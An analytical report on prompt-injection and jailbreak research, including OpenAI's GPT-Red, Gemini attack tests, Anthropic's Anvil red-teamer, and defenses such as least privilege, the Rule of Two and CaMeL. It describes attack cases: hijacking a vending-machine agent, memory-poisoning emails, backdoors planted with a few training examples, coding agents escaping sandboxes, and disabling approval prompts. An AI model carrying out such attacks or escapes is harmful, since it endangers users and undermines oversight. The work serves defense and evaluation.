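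#### What GPT-Red can see

GPT-Red had a limited number of queries, often saw the probabilities of the defender's words and sometimes saw a full record of the defender's behavior. It did not work from the defender's weights, despite OpenAI's emphasis on full access. Practice on the target seems to have helped a great deal. In a replica of a 2025 public prompt injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human contestants when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could practice on the target first. GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5, succeeding in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for the humans.

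The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of hidden information from that of practice. This matters to the argument that privileged access gives developers an advantage, because any paying customer can practice on a public model. If most of the benefit comes from practice, an outsider with a good replica of the target could get much of it too.

#### How much GPT-5.6 improved

OpenAI reports that, on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. OpenAI defines direct prompt injection as a message in the conversation that tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as the operator's. An early version of GPT-Red discovered one class of these attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general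 ability and no sign that the model had become safer just by refusing legitimate requests.

The results vary greatly between tests. Every figure in the table is the share of attack attempts that succeeded against GPT-5.6.

| Attacks | Where the attacker's text appears | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | In the conversation | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's attacks in the replica of the 2025 contest | In content an agent reads | Under 4% |
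| Human attacks from the 2025 contest, replayed | In content an agent reads | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
| Strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks kept out of training | In content an agent reads | From 11% to just under 50%, depending on the set |

The 0.05% figure in the announcement is for direct injections. It does not measure the chance that a poisoned web page will hijack an agent, which is the danger Atlas users face. Even for direct injections, the figure means one success in 2,000 attempts on average.

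The last row comes from a deliberately severe test. The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also kept some datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of training. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in every evaluation set, and 89% in the best one. Some cases had ambiguous or wrong labels, so no model could have scored perfectly. Even so, Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved," and this test supports that conclusion more than the headline figures do. They also report that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks through images, and attacks spread over several messages, so its success with prompt injection is weaker evidence about those.

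#### Finding a flaw is not fixing it

OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, built by the company Andon Labs, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practiced on a simulation before attacking the live agent. It achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item costing over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and canceled another customer's order.

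The defenders found the flaws first, at little risk. OpenAI disclosed them, but new safeguards were still being tested when it published the results. The success also shows that an attack developed entirely in simulation can work on a live system, which helps defenders and criminals equally if they can build the simulation.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from the models it releases. It deliberately trained harmful skills into GPT-Red and wants to keep them from malicious users while using the model to make its products more resistant to attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, writes more dramatically that OpenAI considers the model too dangerous to share. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from using GPT-Red to check OpenAI's results or test their own agents.

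The search has continued since GPT-5.6. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that in September OpenAI disclosed prompt injections that spread between agents in simulation. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation and plans to train future models to resist these injections.

### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind began running automated attacks on successive versions of its Gemini models in early 2024, well before OpenAI launched Atlas. This evidence comes from a different company and different models, but Milad Nasr and Christopher Choquette-Choo worked on both the Gemini study and GPT-Red. Nasr was also the first author of *The Attacker Moves Second*.

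Shi and colleagues tested whether a planted email or calendar entry could make Gemini send a user's private information, such as a passport number, to an attacker. The information appeared in invented conversations between the user and Gemini. The attacker did not know what the conversations contained, so the same injection had to work across many of them. The attack success rate is the share of test conversations in which the best injection made Gemini send the information to the attacker.

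The researchers used successful attacks on earlier models to train Gemini 2.5 to keep doing the user's task. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. They then ran three automated attack methods from scratch against the new model, with no safeguards around it.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
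| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attack success rate fell by an average of about 47 percentage points across the six comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 still performed as well as other leading models on a public ranking. Developers can evidently make a model harder to hijack without ruining its performance. But a real attacker would choose the method that works best, and for that attacker the success rate fell by 46 points on the email task and only 5 on the calendar task.

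Before running the new attacks, the researchers replayed old ones they had built for Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The researchers say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped at this static test. This is perhaps the best argument for giving defenders a powerful attacker of their own.

Knowing the whole system also helped. When the researchers added a warning telling Gemini 2.5 not to disclose private information after it had read untrusted content, the success rate of the strongest calendar attack fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the attack had succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection came from the warning and the retraining added a little. The warning could also stop an agent from sharing information when the user wants it to, and the researchers suspect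 it would work less well against longer attacks than in their simple test.

Shi and colleagues also found that Gemini's robustness did not improve in step with its general abilities. Models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they were also better at following the attacker's instructions. They conclude that training against attacks is necessary but not sufficient.

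### What the developers concede and what they leave out

OpenAI agrees with its critics that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'," and compares it to scams aimed at people. When Atlas launched, George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that some risk would always remain in systems that act on natural language. OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether finding and fixing attacks reduces the danger enough to make an agent like Atlas worth using.

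Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido, doubts it. He told Nolan that automated testing can catch "obvious failures" but does not fix the underlying problem that an agent has no clear boundaries on what it may do or whose instructions it should follow. The calendar result for Gemini fits his view, because the model had learned to resist hostile instructions but still followed them in a tool that its training had not covered. GPT-5.6's results are more encouraging, but OpenAI tested it largely with the same attacker that had helped to train it, so they may not show how well such fixes hold up against other attackers. Eriksen is probably right that the loop can't remove the weakness, but a browser that criminals can hijack once in 10,000 attempts is much safer than one they can hijack half the time.

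The lack of outcome data is a bigger problem for OpenAI. To judge whether developers find flaws first, we would want to know what share of the flaws reported by outsiders the company had already found. OpenAI says its attacker discovered strategies that were missing from outside reports, but it has not said how many of the reported strategies the attacker missed. OpenAI had been hardening Atlas since long before its launch, but Nolan describes how several researchers soon showed that a few words in a Google document or a clipboard link could manipulate the agent. Two months later, OpenAI published an account of its improved defenses that did not report a measured fall in successful attacks.

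The GPT-Red figures measure how a model behaves under attacks that OpenAI chose, not how many real Atlas users were harmed or protected. The contest test also left out the product's other safeguards, which probably made the model look more vulnerable than the finished product is.

Developers also decide what to test, what an attacker may do in the test and which results to publish. The University of Sydney (2025) published a call for independent audits of Atlas, asking OpenAI to "prove, not simply promise" that its safeguards can withstand determined attackers. Developers do publish some unflattering results, such as Google DeepMind's 94.6% result and the severe tests by OpenAI's researchers that GPT-5.6 often failed. Bias in the test's rules is harder to correct, because a developer can only simulate attackers it has thought of. GPT-Red's rules usually limited it to changing a single tool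 response or a small set of files, while a criminal can combine several planted messages with a stolen password.

OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, give it narrow instructions and check carefully before approving a purchase or an email. These precautions limit the damage even when attackers find a flaw before OpenAI does.

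## The case for limiting what a compromised AI system can do

Keeping an agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, as OpenAI advises, protects a user even against undiscovered flaws. People who hold the third view want to apply the same principle of limited access to whole systems. They assume that a persistent attacker will sometimes take control of the model, and they restrict its permissions so that the attacker gains little.

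The expected loss from repeated attacks is the chance that at least one succeeds, multiplied by what a success costs the victim.

Even if better training cuts an attack's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 per attempt, an attacker who can make 50,000 attempts will still almost certainly succeed at least once. Halving the damage a successful attack can do halves the expected loss however many attempts the attacker makes. Against an attacker limited to 200 attempts, the better training would help more than halving the damage. The case for limits is therefore strongest where attackers can easily make many attempts and nobody is counting them.

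### Why prompt injection differs from older flaws

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published an argument for this view on its blog, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C. The post warned engineers against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, the older flaw it resembles.

SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a web form, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Engineers can fix this properly with parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command.

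Developers cannot apply the same fix inside a language model, because the model receives their instructions and the untrusted text as one sequence of tokens and only predicts the next one. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Developers can train the model to ignore such text, or mark where the CV begins and ends, but neither step enforces a boundary between their instructions and the CV.

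David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy." A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and less damaging, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

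This is a good argument that training can't provide a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often attacks will succeed. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's results show that training can greatly lower their success rate.

Developers should assume that whoever controls the text a model reads can use every tool the model can call. They should constrain those tools with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule whatever the model writes. Marking untrusted text is worth doing, but lists of forbidden phrases are of little use because attackers can keep rephrasing. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and the failures may reveal it early.

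SQL injection dates from the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and became rare only after a decade of breaches pushed developers toward safer defaults. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build AI into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarizes email needs to read it, but not to delete it or change the account's password.

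David C passes on a stricter version from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger can't search a user's inbox, so a model that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The rule is simple, but it would stop an assistant from checking a stranger's invitation against the user's calendar, which is the sort of task people want an assistant to do.

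Researchers at the University of Washington carried out a proof-of-concept attack on ChatGPT Atlas, in which one website stole information from another site embedded in it. They found that similar attacks were possible under the right conditions in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet. The browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. This is some evidence for limiting what an agent can do, although it comes from only a handful of browsers, which differ in many other ways.

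Coding agents often need broad powers, so developers run them in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files and networks a program can reach. Sophos, a security company, notes that sandboxing can limit the damage from a compromised agent, but users of some popular agents have to turn it on themselves. Agents can also escape their sandboxes. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) lists a study of seven such escapes by coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents rarely broke the sandbox directly. More often, they used their permission to write files to leave code that trusted software outside the sandbox later ran.

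### The Rule of Two

Developers who apply least privilege still need to know which combinations of permissions are dangerous. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes one: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read a hostile instruction, collect the user's secrets and send them to the attacker.

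Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's version because it includes actions such as deleting a file or making a purchase, even if no data leaves. An agent that needs all three properties must either have supervision, such as a person's approval, or start a new session with an empty context.

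Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's details (A and B), so it needs the user's approval before it books or pays, and it opens only web addresses from trusted sources. A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms (A and C), but it runs in a sandboxed browser that isn't logged in to anything. An internal coding agent changes production systems (B and C), and a filter removes material from authors the company doesn't trust.

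An agent can also switch pairs partway through a task. It might first search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connections before opening the company's files. A hostile web page could still influence what the agent does with the files, but the agent could no longer send them anywhere.

The rule is easy to check, which is an advantage over a claim that a model resists 99% of attacks. But its categories are coarse. Someone has to decide which inputs are trustworthy, and a message from a colleague stops being trustworthy if an attacker takes over the colleague's account.

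### Separating the reader from the actor

Another approach is to split the agent into a reader model, which processes the untrusted text but has no tools, and an actor model, which calls the tools but never sees the text. A hostile instruction can still reach the actor if the reader passes it a summary containing that instruction, so the actor has to be able to use the reader's output without reading it.

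CaMeL solves this problem with a program. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which David C describes as one of the first major publications on the design approach. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the time of a meeting in an email and add it to the calendar. It works as follows:

1. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: find the email, extract the time, create the event.
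2. A reading model with no tools extracts the time from the email.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It handles the extracted time as a value and keeps a record of where the value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks that record against security policies. A policy might forbid sending a private document to an address that came from a stranger's email.

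A hostile sentence in the email can produce the wrong meeting time, but it can't add a step that forwards the inbox, because the planning model wrote all the steps before anything read the email. This restores some of the separation between instructions and data that parameterized queries gave databases, but it does so outside the model.

On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. "Provable" here means that the protection follows from the interpreter's rules, so an attacker gains nothing by making another thousand attempts to persuade the model. It still depends on correct software and sensible policies. The cost of seven percentage points looks small beside that of the filter PIGuard, which nearly halved the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed and still failed against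 adaptive attacks in most scenarios. (The two tests used different setups, so the comparison is rough.)

CaMeL's drawbacks depend heavily on the task. A planner can write the steps for "add this meeting to my calendar" in advance, but not for "deal with whatever is in my inbox," because the right steps depend on what the messages contain. Someone also has to write the policies, and if a policy is strict, the system will keep interrupting the user for permission.

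### An email assistant with two sets of rights

An assistant that reads a user's inbox, summarizes new mail and sends replies has all three of the properties Meta lists. An attacker could send the user an email containing hidden instructions, and the model might obey them.

If a compromised email assistant can write to any address, the attacker can have it collect private messages and send them to an account the attacker controls. Ordinary code in the mail system can limit this by rejecting any recipient the user hasn't written to before. The compromised model may still try to send the messages, but the attacker would have to control an address the user has already written to in order to receive them.

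The limit does not prevent harm that involves people the user knows. OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas got an agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, who would be on almost any list of known contacts. A compromised assistant could also send fraudulent messages to the user's friends, who would find them more convincing because they came from the user's account. It could also cause harm without sending anything, by leaving an urgent message out of its summary.

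The table compares this limit with two others for an assistant that has no other way to communicate. An assistant that can also open web pages may be able to leak data through the addresses it requests.

| Harm | Any recipient | Known recipients only | Steps fixed before reading, as in CaMeL | User confirms every message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private mail goes to a stranger | Possible | Blocked, unless the attacker controls a known address | Blocked, if the policies cover it | Blocked if the user notices |
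| Fraudulent mail goes to friends | Possible | Possible | Blocked, unless the task includes writing to them | Blocked if the user notices |
| Resignation letter goes to the chief executive | Possible | Possible | Blocked, unless the task includes writing to the executive | Blocked if the user notices |
| The summary is false or incomplete | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The limit on new recipients probably gives the most protection for the effort. It takes little code, stops the theft of an entire inbox in most cases, and only affects messages to new recipients. A person who mostly writes to colleagues would hardly notice it, but a salesperson who writes to strangers all day would soon turn it off.

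None of these designs protects the content of what an assistant tells its user, such as a summary. Microsoft (2026) reports numerous real attempts to plant lasting recommendations in the memory of AI assistants, so that the assistants favor a particular company when users later ask for advice. In its invented example, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog, and the button plants a recommendation for a supplier in the assistant's memory. Weeks later, the assistant recommends that supplier, and the finance chief commits millions to it. The assistant takes no forbidden action, because the finance chief signs the contract. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response.

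### Four reports from July 2026

Within about ten days in July 2026, four teams published attacks on AI agents or weaknesses in them. Their work concerned a browser assistant, an agent's memory, an open-weight model and the connectors that link chatbots to other software. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argues that the four cases share one flaw. Limits on what the system could do would have helped in each case, though not always the same limits.

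Manifold Security found that other browser extensions could impersonate the user of Claude for Chrome and start any of nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's mail, documents and calendar. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic had already restricted outside callers to a fixed set of tasks in May, in response to an earlier flaw. This application of least privilege stopped other extensions from giving the assistant arbitrary instructions. But Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* describes the fix as limiting the possible requests without changing who could make them. Users in the default mode would still see an approval box, but those who had switched on "Act without asking" would not. Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with automatic action. Anthropic had not patched it by July 14.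 Denying the assistant access to the mail account would have protected the mail in either mode.

Attacks on memory expose a gap in the Rule of Two, which applies within a single session. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one crafted email plants an instruction in an agent's long-term memory. The instruction stays dormant until the user discusses a sensitive subject such as health or finance, and then the agent sends the information to the attacker. The later session may contain private data and a means of communication but no new outside content, so it appears to follow the rule. A developer could close the gap by treating any memory that an agent wrote after reading untrusted content as untrusted too. Limiting who the agent can send information to would also help, because the attacker still has to receive the stolen information.

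Constantin's report on open-weight models was about backdoors, hidden behavior that someone trains into a model before others download it. In what appears to be the same research, ThreatCluster (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear used ten malicious training examples, at a cost of under $100, to implant a backdoor that would make the model run an attacker's code. CaMeL would be a weak defense against such a backdoor because it depends on a trustworthy planning model. A sandbox without passwords or network access would contain much of the damage, since it works the same way whether the model is deceived, faulty or hostile from the start.

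PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked connectors for six weeks and found that one of them changed every nine minutes on average, or roughly 6,700 changes. It described no break-in, but some connectors gained permission to write data or to access more of it. An administrator who approved a connector when it could only read may now be running one that can write. PromptArmor also describes settings that help, such as one in ChatGPT that keeps newly added actions switched off. Limits need to block whatever nobody has approved, or they will loosen without anyone deciding to loosen them.

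The four cases have less in common than Constantin suggests. The browser flaw was a failure to check who was giving the order, which engineers can fix by ordinary means, and the connector problem was administrative. In all four cases, though, the damage depended on how much the agent could reach. Chu, who surveyed 116 papers on agent security, also found that none of their benchmarks test attacks that build up across sessions or lie hidden in a model's weights. CaMeL's score on AgentDojo therefore doesn't show how it would handle a poisoned memory or a backdoored model.

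### When people approve without reading

Most of these designs rely on a person when a task needs more power than the rules allow. Meta admits that a user may confirm a warning blindly, but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

How often a system asks for confirmation matters because an inattentive user may approve a malicious action, so confirmation isn't a hard limit. If an injection works with probability *p* and the user approves the resulting action with probability *q*, the attack succeeds with probability *pq*. Against a user who catches nine malicious requests out of ten, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts on average. This usefully delays the attacker but doesn't reduce the damage from a successful attack. A user who has just refused a strange request may check the next one more carefully, but one who has approved fifty harmless requests that morning probably won't.

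Confirmation also fails if an attacker can turn it off. In a Zenity security demonstration reported by The Decoder, one click on a tampered link created a ChatGPT agent with access to the victim's connected accounts. The attack set every approval requirement to "Never ask." An approval rule protects the user only if neither the agent nor the content it reads can change the rule.

Notebookcheck advises readers not to rely on permission pop-ups in AI browsers and quotes Zenity's Stav Cohen, who recommends assuming that attackers will hijack the agent and removing all the access it doesn't need. Putting limits on access ahead of confirmation seems right. Confirmation works best for rare, consequential actions that a person can judge at a glance, such as a payment to a new recipient, but it works badly when a background agent makes hundreds of small changes while its user is asleep. Meta is researching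 AI overseers for such cases, but an overseer that reads the same hostile text could be tricked by it too.

### When the answer is the harm

Limits on action do little against jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user and usually wants only text. A chatbot with no tools, memory or private data satisfies every rule in this section but can still explain how to make a weapon.

Sandboxing doesn't help much even when a jailbroken model writes attack software, because the user can copy the code and run it elsewhere. The closest equivalent to least privilege is to limit who can make such requests. Anthropic does this by relaxing some safeguards only for the vetted customers of Mythos 5.1. Everyone else uses a model that still relies on its own refusals and on classifiers to resist jailbreaks, and these are the defenses persistent attackers have had the most success against.

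## How automated attackers compare with human testers

Developers have long relied on people to test refusals and classifiers. Some are contractors, and others are freelancers paid a bounty for each serious jailbreak they report. If automated attackers only rediscover what these people find, running them longer adds little for criminals or developers. But if they find in a day what takes people weeks, a developer who tests only with people may release systems that a well-equipped attacker can break within days.

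Earlier comparisons had mixed results. Human contestants beat automated search in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, but OpenAI's GPT-Red did far better than people in the company's replica of a prompt injection contest. In November 2026, Anthropic published a more detailed comparison as part of its results for Anvil, an automated red-teaming system.

### How Anvil works

Anthropic built Anvil from Claude and an earlier tool called the Investigator Agent. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anvil runs many separate Claude sessions that attack the target in parallel. Researchers can give the sessions starting ideas. Each session reads the target's replies and revises its approach, often over a long conversation. Anvil relies mainly on Claude's reasoning to plan these attacks. Anthropic also uses Anvil to compare and improve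 classifiers.

Anvil generally succeeds more often when it uses a stronger Claude model, which fits the trend Panfilov and colleagues found. Its tools probably matter too. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 internal cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic's best earlier attacker completed 75. The earlier system could rewind a conversation, but it lacked tools for probing the classifiers' scores and exploring complicated attacks. Part of the improvement may therefore come from access to those scores, which ordinary customers don't have.

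### Eight questions about biology

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a target the company set in February 2026 to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as its hundreds of bounty participants combined. Anthropic would meet the target if a report concluded that its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the participants'. It marked the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early.

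Anthropic (2026) compared Anvil with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. Anvil attempted the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers, which makes 24 combinations. Its best jailbreak was more severe than the best human submission in 23 of them and equally severe in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, and the bounties took weeks to months.

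In one bounty round, human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. That is about 60 hours a week for the whole group, the equivalent of one and a half full-time jobs. A bounty can attract many participants who together do only a modest amount of work.

Anvil's 24 to 48 hours are also not comparable with the testers' 430 hours, because its sessions run in parallel, so the total machine time was longer. It is better to compare results from the same number of requests. 智东西 reports that Anvil's jailbreaks were still more severe on average in that comparison, so its lead does not come only from trying more often.

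The 24 combinations use the same eight questions three times, so they are not independent trials. But Anvil led on every question against at least two of the three classifiers. If people and Anvil were equally likely to lead on each question, Anvil would have a 1 in 256 chance of leading on all eight. Luck is a poor explanation for the result, although unequal access or effort could explain some of it.

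Anthropic also compared three of Anvil's universal jailbreaks with the two best candidates from its latest bounty round. Anvil's were more severe on average and in the worst case. This is probably the more worrying biology result, because universal jailbreaks spread easily.

### Which cybersecurity successes count

In the cybersecurity tests, the target model had to carry out a complete attack in a simulated environment without triggering its classifiers. Anthropic used two internal sets of tasks and two public ones. Of the public sets, ExploitBench V8 has 41 tasks based on old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and ExploitGym uses old flaws in open-source software. Anvil got a safeguarded Claude Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the tasks. On ExploitBench, the hardest set, Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages per task.

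Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages even with the safeguards off, because the attacks themselves are difficult. With the safeguards on, they took 1,000 to 10,000, and the largest increase was 28-fold. The safeguards did not stop Anvil, but each extra message it had to send might get a criminal's account closed.

Anthropic then invited outside experts to attempt six of its internal tasks on four models, for a total of 24 combinations of task and model. The experts tried 22 combinations and reported success in 11 (50%). Anthropic examined the records and found that in nine of those 11, the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run attack code. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful only if the safeguarded target completes every step itself, so by its definition the experts succeeded in two of the 22 combinations (9%).

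Both ways of counting make sense, but they measure different things. If the second model could have completed the whole attack alone, the attack is not evidence about the target's safeguards, and Anthropic is right to exclude it. If the second model needed something that only the target could provide, the target helped with an attack that its safeguards were meant to prevent. Running the second model alone on the same nine tasks would show which is true. Without that control, two is a fair count of the target's complete failures but may be too low as a measure of the danger to victims, because a criminal would combine the two models.

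The dispute affects only the size of Anvil's lead. Anvil met the strict definition in all 24 combinations, first succeeding in each after 0.5 to 3.5 hours. It also completed the ExploitBench and Firefox tasks that the experts had failed to complete.

Two expert teams also spent more than 225 hours and over 42,000 requests looking for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 without finding one. Anvil succeeded 24 times, but an attack that completes one task may not work on the next, so these successes do not amount to a universal jailbreak. They still mean that failing to find one is weak evidence that a system can resist a patient attacker with a single task in mind.

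### Requests needed to expose hidden reasoning

Anthropic also tested whether an attacker could make a protected model reveal its normally hidden reasoning on mathematics, science and programming tasks. A leak counted as substantial only if the exposed reasoning passed a preset threshold for completeness.

Anvil produced its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. That ratio is based on only one first success for each side, and the timing of a first success depends heavily on luck. If both sides found leaks at constant rates, a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio would run from about 6 to about 9,000. Anvil was almost certainly more efficient, but its advantage could be much smaller or larger than 235 to 1.

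The number of tasks broken is more informative. By the time Anvil had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. Anvil used about 132,000 requests in total, and the experts used 2.04 million. The worst leaks on each side were about equally severe, so Anvil's advantage here was in efficiency and coverage, not severity.

The human experts spent more than 27 hours before their first substantial leak. If that figure and the 102,200 requests describe the same campaign, they sent about one request a second, far faster than anyone can type, so they must have used scripts. This part of the comparison is better understood as one between two kinds of automation, with people directing the less efficient one.

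### What people found that Anvil missed

Anthropic sampled attack records from human testers and Anvil, and had Claude sort the methods into 54 types of strategy. Both used 30 of the types, only the human testers used another 18, and only Anvil used the remaining 6. A developer that replaced its human testers with Anvil would have missed a third of the known types.

The 18 types that only people used were less effective than those that only Anvil used, with median scores of 0.38 and 0.65. Anvil may have skipped some of the 18 because they rarely work, but a weak strategy can become useful after a developer blocks the strong ones. Among the 30 types that both used, Anvil had the higher average score in 21.

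Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches. The same method gives a rough idea of how many types of strategy both sides missed. With 48 types in one catch, 36 in the other and 30 in both, the estimate is

48 × 36 / 30 ≈ 58,

which would leave about four types that neither side found. The true number is probably higher. The method assumes that every type is equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent, whereas difficult strategies tend to escape everyone. Researchers can also give Anvil starting ideas, which would increase the overlap if those ideas came from people. And the classification itself came from Claude, the model that powers Anvil, so it may share some of Anvil's blind spots.

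Anvil is also limited as a criminal tool because it needs a Claude model that will carry out attacks. When Anthropic turned on the attacking model's safeguards, these blocked up to 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. A criminal who built a copy of Anvil with a Claude subscription would therefore get a few sessions through, but the system depends on hundreds of long sessions and would lose most of its effectiveness. Criminals would have to use weaker open-weight models instead.

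### An outside test with cheaper attackers

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used a small open-weight model as the attacker. It ran the attacks on 7,826 harmful requests with HackAgent, its own open-source toolkit. The study had no human testers, so it can't show whether people or software find more jailbreaks. But it comes from outside Anthropic and suggests what an attacker can do without Anthropic's resources.

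The table gives the attack success rate for each of the four types of attack, as a share of attempts.

| Type of attack | Learns from the target's replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Branching search | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated revision | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| One rewording | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

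The repeated-revision tests covered only part of the harmful requests, so those figures are less reliable.

On Opus 4.8, branching search succeeded 50 times as often per attempt as fixed templates. Part of that gap arises because the institute applied six templates to every request and counted each application as a separate attempt. Counting this way can make a static test look weaker than it is, because every failed variant lowers its success rate. Even if all 80 template successes had involved different requests, the templates would have broken about 1% of the requests, and search would still have been ahead by a factor of about eight.

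The distinction between static and adaptive attacks is less clear for Fable 5.1. Nearly half of the confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 came from a single rewording, with no feedback from the target. Apparently, a model can resist well-known templates and still be jailbroken by a new wording on the first attempt. An attacker that writes a new request each time may therefore find many weaknesses without adapting to the target.

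These rates are far below that of Anvil, which succeeded in all 24 of its cybersecurity combinations. The branching search allowed at most three rounds of revision, while Anvil kept making progress over thousands of messages. The studies differ in tasks, targets and access, but the most likely explanation is that a small model stops finding useful revisions sooner than a leading one. If so, the institute's finding that extra revisions add little applies to weak attackers and should not reassure a developer facing a strong one.

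### How judging rules change the rate

HackAgent judged attempts in two stages. A fast scorer guided the attack and flagged apparent successes, and a panel of five models from five companies reviewed only the flagged attempts. In the repeated-revision attacks on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 15.5% of the flagged attempts. Without the panel, the reported success rate would have been about 49% instead of 7.66%.

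The number of judges who have to agree also matters. The next table covers the two types of attack that all three models faced, branching search and one rewording, with 15,652 attempts per model.

| Judges who must call the reply harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least one of five | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four, the study's main rule | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
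| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most resistant model under every rule, but which of the other two is least resistant depends on the rule. For the same replies, the measured rate for Opus 4.8 is more than seven times as high under the most lenient rule as under the strictest.

The strictest rule, which requires all five judges to agree, reflects one judge's standard more than a consensus. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash called only 20% of the flagged attempts harmful, while the other four judges called 58.3% to 66.5% of them harmful. Because Gemini so often disagrees, the four-of-five rule usually requires all of the other four to agree. Using judges from several companies prevents one company's model from deciding the result in the attacker's favor, but the panel can still be wrong. The institute read small samples of the replies but has not had people check the confirmed jailbreaks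 at scale.

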